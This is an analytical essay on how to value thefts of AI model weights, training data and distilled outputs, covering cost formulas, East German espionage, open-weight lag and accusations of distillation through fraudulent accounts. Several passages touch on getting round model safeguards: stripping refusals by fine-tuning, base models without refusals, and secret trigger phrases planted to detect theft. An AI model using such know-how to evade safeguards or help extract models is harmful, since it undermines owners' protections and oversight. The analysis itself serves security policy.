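Take an invented laboratory that spends $1 billion on a model: $150 million on the final run, $100 million on runs that failed, and $750 million on research, data and salaries. What the weights would cost to replace depends on who is replacing them. A rival with a strong research team might need little more than the run itself. If each attempt costs $150 million and has a 75% chance of working, the expected cost is:

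$150 million / 0.75 = $200 million

A newcomer would also have to repeat much of the research and might pay close to the full $1 billion, so stealing the same file could save one thief five times as much as another.

Research costs are also easy to count more than once. If the laboratory builds three models on the same $750 million of research, and an analyst includes the full amount in each model's value, the three valuations will together include $2.25 billion of research costs. Dividing the $750 million among the models avoids this error, but any particular split is somewhat arbitrary. A thief who steals the weights also gets a working model but not the research itself, including the records of what failed and the knowledge of how to build the next model.

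### How quickly the replacement cost falls

Whatever the starting figure, it will not last. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need only about a sixth as much computing to reach the same capability a year later. If the whole replacement cost falls at that rate, then after t months:

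replacement cost = original cost / 6^(t/12)

For weights that cost $1 billion to produce, the formula gives:

| Months since training | Replacement cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 3 | $640 million |
| 6 | $410 million |
| 12 | $170 million |
| 24 | $28 million |

The replacement cost falls by about 14% a month and halves in less than five months, so a valuation that omits the date of the theft is close to useless. If thieves copy the weights a year after training and the owner reports the $1 billion it spent as its loss, that figure is about six times the replacement cost.

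The example assumes that the replacement only has to match the old model, not the best current one, and that whoever builds it knows the improved methods, although some of these may be trade secrets. It also assumes that chip prices stay the same and that progress is smooth. In practice, one good idea might halve the cost in a week, and then little might change for three months.

The most doubtful assumption is that every cost shrinks as fast as the computing. Salaries and expert-written data do not become six times cheaper each year. If computing makes up 60% of the original $1 billion and the rest stays constant, the replacement cost after twelve months is:

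$600 million / 6 + $400 million = $500 million

That is three times the figure in the table. The cost also depends on the annual rate of progress. With everything else as in the table, threefold progress would leave $330 million after a year, and tenfold progress would leave $100 million. An analyst should probably present the range rather than the single line.

### Why computing is a poor stand-in for value

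Training compute is hard to defend as a measure of a model's value, although regulators like to measure models by it because it is a single number that a company can report. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

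If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A valuation based on compute would assign that same amount to a market-leading model that could earn many times as much and to a model that nobody wants.

Valuing a model by its training compute also becomes misleading as training gets more efficient. With sixfold yearly progress, a model that took 10^26 operations to train last year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 today. The two versions would be equally capable and could win the same customers, but the older one would look six times as valuable. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, so an outsider using this method may also start with the wrong number.

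Compute still matters, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But research involves thousands of experiments across many models, and a count of the operations in one final training run leaves them out. Total research computing gives some indication of what a laboratory would have to spend to catch up, but the final run is little help in valuing one stolen file.

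### Three checkpoints, three values

A single training programme can produce checkpoints with very different values.

An unreleased model is usually the most valuable commercially, since no rival has had a chance to respond to it. It is also the hardest to value, because it has no sales, so an analyst has to forecast its income based on the company's plans. If the company expects to release the model in a month and earn $400 million from it in a year, a theft threatens that income. If the company plans to use the model only internally, the direct income at risk may be close to zero, although the replacement cost is just as high.

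A base model is a checkpoint from before the company trained it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The cost method values it at the cost of replacing the finished model minus the cost of the remaining training. If a finished model would cost $400 million to replace and the final tuning accounts for $60 million of that, the base model is valued at $340 million. A commercial valuation therefore ranks the base model below the finished one. A security agency might well rank it higher, because it has no refusals to remove. No loss figure in dollars will show this difference in security risk, which is smaller if a thief can remove the finished model's refusals with a little fine-tuning.

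An obsolete model may be worth almost nothing commercially, whatever it cost. After two years, the $1 billion model in the table would cost $28 million to replace, and even that overstates its value if an equally good model is free to download.

Checkpoints from the same run also overlap, because the last one can do nearly everything that the others can. If a thief copies 50 of them, an analyst should value the best one and add only the extra value of the other 49. These earlier checkpoints can help researchers study how the model developed or let a laboratory resume training from an earlier point.

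### Pricing expert-made data

The market method is much more promising for training data, because specialised companies sell such data. But most of their contracts are private, and a reported contract value is hard to use without the terms. The analyst needs to know how many tasks the buyer received, whether anyone else could buy them, and whether the price included the software that grades the answers.

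The value of a stolen dataset depends most on whether its owner sells it or keeps it exclusive. Suppose a seller pays experts $800 for each of 10,000 graded tasks, $8 million in all, and sells the set to four laboratories for $3 million each. If a fifth laboratory steals a copy, it saves the $3 million purchase price rather than the $8 million production cost, and the seller loses at most one $3 million sale. If one laboratory had instead commissioned the set for its own use, the thief could not have bought it and would have had to spend about $8 million to make another. The owner's loss could then be zero or more, depending on how much business the thief's improved model took away.

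A training environment, the simulated workplace or software in which a model practises, has a different cost structure. Building a realistic copy of an accounting system might cost $300,000, and writing each task for it $1,000. An environment with 500 tasks would then cost $800,000 to reproduce. A thief who stole only the tasks would save less than the $500,000 they cost to write, because they are of little use without the system they refer to.

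Experts' fees do not fall sixfold a year, so the cost of replacing a dataset may hardly change. But the data becomes less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from a task it already solves every time. If the thief's current model reliably solves 4,000 of the 10,000 tasks, only the other 6,000 are still worth replacing, at a cost of 6,000 × $800 = $4.8 million. A better model next year might leave only 1,000 useful tasks, worth $800,000, although the full dataset originally cost $8 million.

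## Measure what the taker gains

A thief's gain can be much larger than the owner's loss, as when an intelligence agency runs a copied model privately. It can also be much smaller, since an activist who posts stolen weights online earns nothing, while the owner may lose most of the income the model would have earned. Export controls made for security reasons depend on the thief's gain, so an analyst has to estimate it separately.

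### What East Germany gained from its spies

The best measurement of a taker's gain comes from East Germany during the Cold War. The Stasi, its ministry of state security, kept an electronic register of the scientific and technical information that informants in the West delivered, and the register happened to survive the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to test whether the stolen information made East German industry more productive.

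The register lists 189,725 items from nearly 3,000 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators tagged each one with keywords such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". The two economists used the most common keywords to assign 151,627 items to at least one of 16 industrial sectors. They then compared these deliveries with each sector's total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and machinery do not explain. If two factories have the same workers and machines but one produces twice as much, its total factor productivity is twice as high.

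An earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), sets out the design in detail. For each sector, they counted the items that arrived over three years, relative to the sector's output, and compared this with the change in its productivity gap with the same sector in West Germany over the following three years. They allowed for lasting differences between sectors, events that hit every sector at once, patent applications on both sides and the initial gap. Sectors caught up more than usual after unusually large deliveries of secrets. In the draft, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

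The Stasi might have sent its spies to sectors where it already expected the gap to change, which would make espionage look more or less useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson addressed this in two ways. One method used only the flow they could predict from informants who were already active in 1970, before later priorities could affect recruitment. The other used informants who stopped reporting, most of them probably because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one. They also found no similar pattern in the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen material.

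In the published version, they estimate that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. Turned around, this means that espionage left East German productivity about 15% higher than it would have been:

1 / (1 − 0.133) ≈ 1.15

*Stealing trade secrets* (2020), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The paper's 2017 draft had put the improvement at 6.5% and the return at 4.6 billion euros in 1988. The economists more than doubled their estimate between versions while using the same archive, so the 15% depends a good deal on how they built the model.

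In the draft, the estimated effect of the espionage on West German productivity was close to zero and not statistically significant. Glitz and Meyersson had expected this, because companies in the two countries hardly competed for the same customers. Productivity is not the same as profit, and a few West German companies may have lost export sales. Still, an analyst who judged the Stasi's programme by its victims' losses would probably have concluded that it hardly mattered.

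Most of what the Stasi collected seems to have been of little use. Its evaluators rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect per item. Items with low grades also seemed to help more than average ones, which suggests that the grades were unreliable or the estimates imprecise. Still, a count of stolen files is weak evidence of what a thief gained.

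The East German sectors that were already close to West German productivity gained the most from each item, presumably because their engineers knew how to use it. In computers and electronics, which the Stasi targeted most heavily, West German productivity was 416% higher than East Germany's in 1989, and by the draft's estimate it would have been 562% higher without the espionage. Even an enormous theft programme only slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West in this sector.

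### Why the 15% does not carry over to other countries

The 15% may not apply to China or Russia, because it depends on conditions that few pairs of countries share. The Stasi recruited in a neighboring country that spoke the same language. East Germany's planned economy let state companies send the Stasi lists of what they wanted, and the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi office on its premises. A Western embargo also kept East Germany from buying much of what it stole. A country that can license technology, hire foreign engineers or buy the product and take it apart would gain less from stealing the same documents.

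The Soviet Union faced the same embargo and did worse. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017) recounts that the Soviets often struggled to use the technology they stole, and that many acquisitions led to technical dead ends. A successful theft therefore doesn't establish that the taker can use what was stolen.

Espionage also did harm inside East Germany, where sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, judged the programme a failure because its secrecy clashed with the openness that research needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree, and their estimate of the gain already allows for the lost patents. But they suspect that the investment in espionage lost much of its value in 1990, when East German companies lost their informants and had to compete with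 companies used to doing their own research.

Glitz and Meyersson argue that stolen information may still raise productivity in much the same way, especially in countries with strong central governments. That seems plausible for manufacturing secrets, but model weights differ. They take less skill to use than a stolen circuit diagram did, which raises the taker's gain. However, they lose their value within months, which lowers the gain, whereas a good chemical process might stay useful for a decade.

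### Months and computing power

Lead time and computing saved describe a gain in AI better than money does. Lead time is how many months later a rival would have reached the same capability without the stolen asset. If a laboratory steals a model in January and would have built an equal one by May, the lead time is four months. Computing saved is the computation the rival no longer has to do. Analysts usually state it as a multiple, so a threefold saving means reaching the same capability with a third of the computing.

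The two can be converted roughly into each other. Since training methods become about six times more efficient each year, a laboratory that is short of chips can simply wait for better methods. If an asset reduces the computing a laboratory needs by a factor of s, waiting would achieve the same saving after:

months = 12 × ln(s) / ln(6)

A threefold saving comes to about 7 months and a tenfold saving to about 15. These figures probably overestimate lead time, because a real laboratory would also buy or rent more chips while it waited. The conversion is more useful for catching inconsistent claims. Someone who says that a theft saved a rival nine-tenths of its computing but only two weeks has to explain what else was slowing the rival down.

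### How far behind the followers are

Published comparisons of leading and following models usually measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The lead time gained from a theft depends on how long the follower would otherwise need to reach the leader's current level, which can be very different.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored open-weight and closed models on one scale as of December 3, 2026. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best public model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

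Moonshot needs another 31 points to have a model that scores 368. That will take a little over five months if it improves by 6 points a month, and less than three if it improves by 12. A backward gap, such as the 93 days here, equals the lead time only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did over the same range of scores.

A backward gap also depends on the day of measurement, because it grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. But *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on whether the model restored the reputation of the country's laboratories, reports that Moonshot launched it on October 24, when the gap was 53 days. The launch date is better for estimating what a theft would have given Moonshot, since the company could use its own model before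 anyone could download it. The leaders' dates may also be too late, because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

The gap also varies by skill. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared closed models with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably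 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so private benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work.

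| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general ability, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, general ability, December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Leading open-weight models, cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |

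All these gaps are for models that anyone can download, so they are a good guide to what a government without its own laboratory would gain from theft. Without stealing, it could wait a few months and download an equivalent for free. A laboratory that keeps its best model closed may be further ahead than the table suggests, and would then gain less from stealing one.

For a stolen model, the analyst also has to consider its release date. If a rival stays a steady number of months behind the leader's public releases, then:

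months gained = rival's lag + months until the owner releases the model

A rival that runs three months behind gains one month by stealing a model that has been on sale for two months, and six months by stealing a model three months before release. For cyber skills, where the lag is six to seven months, the same thefts would gain it four to five months and nine to ten months, respectively. The formula does not apply to a model the owner never intends to release, so someone has to estimate directly when the rival would have reached that model's level.

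A thief gains even less from a released model in one respect, because they could probably have paid to use it. The stolen copy adds control, since the owner cannot see the thief's questions, cut off access or enforce the model's refusals. A spy agency might pay a lot for that control, but a company that wants help with bookkeeping would not.

### What a rival can do with stolen weights

Stolen weights may bring in little money. Banerjee's short and admittedly hasty essay *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match the owner's prices. If the stolen model were unreleased, the owner could respond by releasing it. The owner could also prove the theft, for example by training the model to react to a secret phrase and then typing that phrase into the thief's service.

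This argument is persuasive about Russia but less so about a large Chinese technology company, which already has data centres and customers and might save itself a training run. The company would still risk exposure if it sold the stolen model openly, but it could reduce that risk by keeping the copy in-house and training its own model on the copy's answers. Stealing the weights would then give it everything that distillation does, and the owner could not cut off its access by closing an account.

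Banerjee also doubts that a rival would learn much about the owner's research from the weights, beyond the model's architecture. A model trained on the owner's internal documents might reveal more if questioned. An intruder who reaches the weights has probably copied the research files too, which would make the gain from the whole intrusion larger than the gain from the weights alone. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but open-weight models only a few months behind would hold the price down.

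The strongest case for a large gain is the theft of an unreleased model that can do AI research. Banerjee imagines a company whose internal model speeds up its research fivefold. A lagging country that stole the model could run its own research at the same speed and might overtake the leader, so the theft would be worth much more than the model's own lead of a few months.

How much the thief gains depends on what it already has. Suppose a research project would take 12 months without AI, and the rival's own model makes its staff 1.5 times as fast, so the project takes 8 months. A stolen model that made them 5 times as fast as they would be without AI would cut the project to 2.4 months, a gain of 5.6 months. But that speed may require thousands of copies working at once on experiments that also need chips. If the rival can run only enough copies to double its staff's speed, the project takes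 6 months and the gain falls to 2 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly notes that companies with more computing power can run more of the best models on their own research. As of April 2026, it judged this advantage perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

Cyber operations need less computing, and here a few months can matter a great deal. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic considers Claude Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, had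 similarly strong abilities.

If an attacker had stolen Mythos Preview in the first week, the defenders would have had almost no head start, because the attacker could have searched the same software at the same time. Anthropic might not have lost any customers, so its loss could have been zero while the attacker gained nearly five months with a capability that nobody else outside the programme had. The 10,000 vulnerabilities are an imperfect measure of what those months were worth, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, and because Anthropic has an interest in showing that its limited release worked.

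### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Distillation leaves records on the owner's servers, so it is the AI case with the most published evidence. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The company says it attributed each campaign to a laboratory with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity.

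The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's help with coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so the grades could guide its own model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is decent evidence that MiniMax valued the new model's answers more than the previous model's.

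Anthropic's announcement does not state how much money the company lost or what capability the laboratories gained. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, estimated the volume of text at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, cites his estimate. Dividing by the 16 million exchanges gives roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The average for a particular campaign could easily fall outside that range, because a request to fix a large program produces far more text than a request to grade one answer.

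CNAS adds that even if the three laboratories divided the tokens among themselves, each share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model. An equal division gives 50 billion to 133 billion each, which is 8 to 21 times as much. But the exchanges were far from equal. Applying the same tokens per exchange to Anthropic's count for each laboratory gives:

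| Laboratory | Exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 120–325 billion |

By these numbers, DeepSeek took less text from Claude than it used to fine-tune R1. The evidence for a large transfer is much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. Anthropic's numbers cover only the campaigns it detected against its own models, so DeepSeek may have taken more than they show.

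A small volume of tokens can also be enough to distil a model. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model. Once a laboratory has enough good examples of a skill, another billion tokens of the same kind may add little, so MiniMax probably did not gain 90 times as much as DeepSeek.

### A several-fold saving in computing

To find out what such text is worth, Epoch AI looked at models whose distillation is public. Smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, which DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, matched the scores of models that had used much more computing. The reduction in computing was several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI distrusts results that vary this much between tests, since they may reflect how closely the training text resembled the test.

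Broader evidence suggests a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The Olmo 3 saving is in data and the mini models' saving is in model size, and neither converts precisely into a saving in computing. Epoch AI concludes that the evidence weakly suggests a several-fold saving.

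It attaches four caveats:

- Small models absorb less. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.
- Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks they were tuned for and worse elsewhere, especially on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.
- The leading laboratories can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers.
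- Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a model to learn by trial and error, so the follower still needs its own training environments and the computing to use them.

DeepSeek could train its small models on R1's full reasoning, but many American companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from customers. A laboratory that distils Claude may therefore gain less from each answer than these experiments imply.

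In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation saves a follower two-thirds of its computing, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold. That would be a very valuable gain, perhaps seven months by the earlier conversion, but the follower would still be well behind. Epoch AI similarly guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it, although a follower that wants only a few narrow skills can save much more.

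### Why nobody can isolate the gain

CNAS thinks governments already have enough evidence to act, but it acknowledges that nobody has measured how much distilled text improves a Chinese model. The direct test would be to train the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled text and once without. Outsiders have neither the original model nor the laboratory's own training data, and the distilled text is scattered across several American companies' records. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also be out of date by the time the runs finished, because laboratories now use American models to generate tasks, clean data and grade answers, and each use may have a different effect.

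Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science benchmarks than on tests of abstract reasoning. Distillation could explain this if software and science skills are easier to copy from another model's answers. But a laboratory with limited computing might produce the same pattern of scores by concentrating on those skills because customers pay for them.

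CNAS has no measurement of the gain, so it argues from the companies' behaviour. It reasons that they are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and that running such campaigns would be a "remarkable strategic error" if they were not worthwhile. This is reasonable, but it supports only a low minimum for the gain, because the sum at stake is small. If Claude's answers cost $15 per million tokens (an invented price), 400 billion tokens would cost the three laboratories $6 million in total. Their willingness to spend that shows that they expected to gain more than a few million dollars plus the trouble of running the accounts, so a gain of $10 million would explain their behaviour as well as a gain of $1 billion.

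CNAS also notes that China's own industry for expert-made training data is weak, which suggests that laboratories there may get such data by distilling. But American data companies also sell to these laboratories, so the laboratories could instead be buying it abroad.

According to 佘, Moonshot attributed the jump in performance of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to original work on the model's architecture and not to copying existing models. A laboratory cannot copy an architecture by distilling a model's answers, but it can use those answers as training text. Good architecture and good training text complement each other, so the company could have benefited from both.

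佘 adds a better argument. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation after K3 came out. Chinese laboratories had released little of note for two months in between, which many people took as proof that they had depended on distillation. Raschka's figures support 佘's argument, since K3 was 95 days behind the leader when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. The gap should have widened if distillation had been the main source of Moonshot's progress and the defences had worked. That inference is uncertain, because Moonshot could have kept training on text it had already collected, and no one outside the companies knows how much the new defences stopped. The two releases discredit the claim that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation, but distillation may still contribute to it.

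### Whether to call it theft, and the claim of lost billions

The two sides also disagree about what to call it. Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, but objects to these campaigns because they used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or for companies under its direction. That definition would exclude an American start-up that did the same thing with false accounts. 佘 regards the accusation as an attack that American companies make from the moral high ground. The law remains unsettled despite the White House memorandum and the House bill on distillation.

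An analyst can estimate the gain from distillation without deciding whether a court would call it misappropriation, because a threefold saving in computing is the same size either way. The legal label matters only for a total of trade-secret theft, which should list distillation on a separate line.

American officials claim that distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost profit. This widely circulated claim goes back to a Bloomberg report. Until officials publish a method, nobody can tell whether "billions" means $2 billion or $50 billion, or which companies and years it covers. The figure also measures the owners' loss, not what the Chinese laboratories gained.

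A usable estimate would have to separate the profit that American laboratories lose because of distillation from the rest of what they lose to Chinese competition. Suppose Chinese models take $3 billion a year in profit from American companies, mostly because the models are cheap and customers can download them. If they would have taken 80% of that profit without any distilled text, distillation costs the American companies $600 million a year. Attributing the whole loss to distillation would overstate its effect fivefold. The estimate depends most on the 80% figure, which requires the same comparison, with and without the distilled text, that no outsider can make.

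## Estimate how much theft a control would prevent and what it would cost

The owner's loss and the taker's gain are both measured per theft. To judge a control, an analyst also has to estimate how many thefts happen in a year, how many of them the control would stop, and what the control would cost. The number of thefts is uncertain because the public record is short and probably leaves out most cases.

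### The public record

The table lists the best-known cases up to late 2026 in which AI weights, code or technical knowledge left a company against its wishes, or in which prosecutors allege that someone tried to take them.

| Route | What left | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Google documents on AI chips and software | 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding convicted of trade-secret theft; appealing |
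| Insider | Conversations in an OpenAI conference room | 2026 | Engineer charged, not convicted |
| Intruder | Weights and code of NovelAI's image generator | 2022 | Company confirmed the breach |
| Intruder | OpenAI employees' discussions of its technology | 2023 | Reported in the press a year later |
| Recipient | Weights of Meta's first Llama model | 2023 | Copies spread publicly |
| Recipient | Compressed weights of an older Mistral model | 2024 | Chief executive confirmed the leak |
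| Customer | Claude's answers, for distillation | 2025–2026 | Accusations by Anthropic and American officials |
| Leak, no known thief | Source code of Anthropic's Claude Code | 2026 | Code became public |

Only three of these cases involved weights, and none of the models was a leading laboratory's best closed model. Meta had given the Llama weights only to researchers it approved, until someone posted them online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access for leaking its model. Both leaks came through people who had received the files from the developer, so a security rule for the developer's own servers would not have stopped either leak.

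Prosecutors allege that an engineer hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a conference-room television to capture confidential talk about OpenAI's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A count of trade-secret prosecutions would omit this case because the charge is intercepting oral communications, as the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) explains. Encrypting the weights would not have prevented the alleged recording, since a recorder copies no files.

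Accusations of distillation grew during 2026. In July the White House science adviser said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). By September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (IBTimes UK, *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms*, 2026). An analyst should count these cases separately. Andrew Lohn, a Georgetown University researcher, told a congressional commission in April that it was uncertain whether federal laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation (Lohn, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

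### From known thefts to a yearly chance

The detection rate is the share of all thefts that the victim or the authorities discover. If an analyst knows it, the total follows:

all thefts = known thefts / detection rate

Five known cases mean 10 thefts if victims detect 50% of thefts, and 100 if they detect 5%. An analyst using public cases also has to allow for victims who detect a theft and keep quiet. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, and that executives had told employees but not the public or the FBI. *Snatched Secrets* (Basu Choudhary and Searle, 2017) cites a survey in which 48% of respondents gave bad publicity as a reason for not reporting computer breaches to the police. If victims detect 20% of thefts and half of those become public, then 10% of all thefts are public, and five public cases mean 50 thefts.

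The analyst calculates a company's yearly chance of theft by dividing the total number of thefts by the number of companies multiplied by the number of years. The table shows this calculation for an invented example of five public cases among ten companies over four years.

| Share of thefts that become public | Thefts in total | Thefts per company per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
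| 50% | 10 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10% | 50 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 5% | 100 | 2.5 | 92% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−thefts per year), which assumes that thefts happen independently and that all ten companies are equally exposed. If thieves return repeatedly to the same two companies, the chance of theft at the other eight is much lower.

The formula gives zero when there are no known cases, which is misleading. If nothing has happened in n years of observation, a statistical rule of thumb is that the true yearly rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Five laboratories that each went four years without a known theft of weights would provide 20 years of observation, so the upper limit would be 0.15 thefts a year per laboratory if they detected every theft. If they detected only 20% of thefts, those 20 years would count as four, and the limit would rise to 0.75. At a detection rate of 5%, it would be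 three. A record of no known thefts is therefore weak evidence of a low theft rate unless the company has good reason to think it would have noticed a theft.

Late discoveries provide a little evidence about the detection rate. If many known thefts took years to discover, the count for the most recent years is still incomplete. The thief's own records are better evidence. The Stasi's register lists what East Germany received, so a historian could check how many of those deliveries West German companies or police knew about at the time. The Cipher Brief's doubtful ratio of 25 hidden Soviet operations to each known one implies a detection rate of about 4%.

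Security tests are the most practical way for an AI company to estimate its detection rate. It can hire testers to try to steal a dummy weights file in 20 different ways and count how many attempts it detects. If it detects four, the measured rate is 20%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so a company that knows of five thefts could have had as few as 11 or more than 80. Hired testers are also probably easier to catch than a foreign intelligence service.

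A government could also estimate the total number of thefts by comparing two independent lists of detected thefts, as ecologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose companies' own monitoring finds six thefts, an intelligence agency finds four, and two are on both lists. The companies caught two of the agency's four, which suggests that they catch half of all thefts, so the total is about 12. Both lists probably contain mostly clumsy thefts, which would make the estimate too low.

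### Who would try, and who could succeed

With so few cases, an analyst has to rely partly on expert judgment about who wants the asset and how well its owner guards it.

Lohn thought that China's motives for stealing American AI had been limited until recently but were growing. The leading models had begun to give an advantage in hacking. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. The companies also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which a spy agency might want more than the model. He described the developers as relative newcomers who have little experience of serious espionage and whose business depends on giving huge numbers of people access.

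Lohn also gave reasons for China not to steal a model. Its companies compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough, and its government worries that a foreign model could carry its designer's views or a hidden trigger. That worry seems more likely to stop China from relying on a stolen model than from stealing one to study. One motive for theft that Lohn described has since weakened, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 has cyber abilities similar to those of the Mythos model he was discussing. That motive returns whenever a laboratory withholds a stronger model.

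Estimates of vulnerability usually start with the scale of security levels in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. Each level should stop attackers up to a certain strength.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources RAND assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
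| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that anyone trying would probably need help from national-security agencies. Since then, AI has made some attacks cheaper. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who combined about 20 AI models, each with its own task, and used ordinary hacking tools against real victims. Companies usually rely on several imperfect layers of defence, and he warned that this works less well against an AI that keeps probing for gaps. He called the danger still more hypothetical than real, but if he is right, some attackers in RAND's third row may soon be able to do what took 100 people in 2024.

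The levels don't come with probabilities, so the analyst has to supply them. Take an invented laboratory at level 2 that expects 0.20 thefts of its weights a year: 0.10 by criminals and insiders, 0.08 by ordinary state operations and 0.02 by a state's top-priority operation. If moving to level 4 would stop 90%, 70% and 10% of these, it prevents:

0.10 × 90% + 0.08 × 70% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 0.15 thefts a year

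That is one theft in about seven years. An analyst who cares mostly about what a rival state could do with the weights should leave criminals out of the estimate, which cuts the benefit to about 0.06.

### Which control acts on which route

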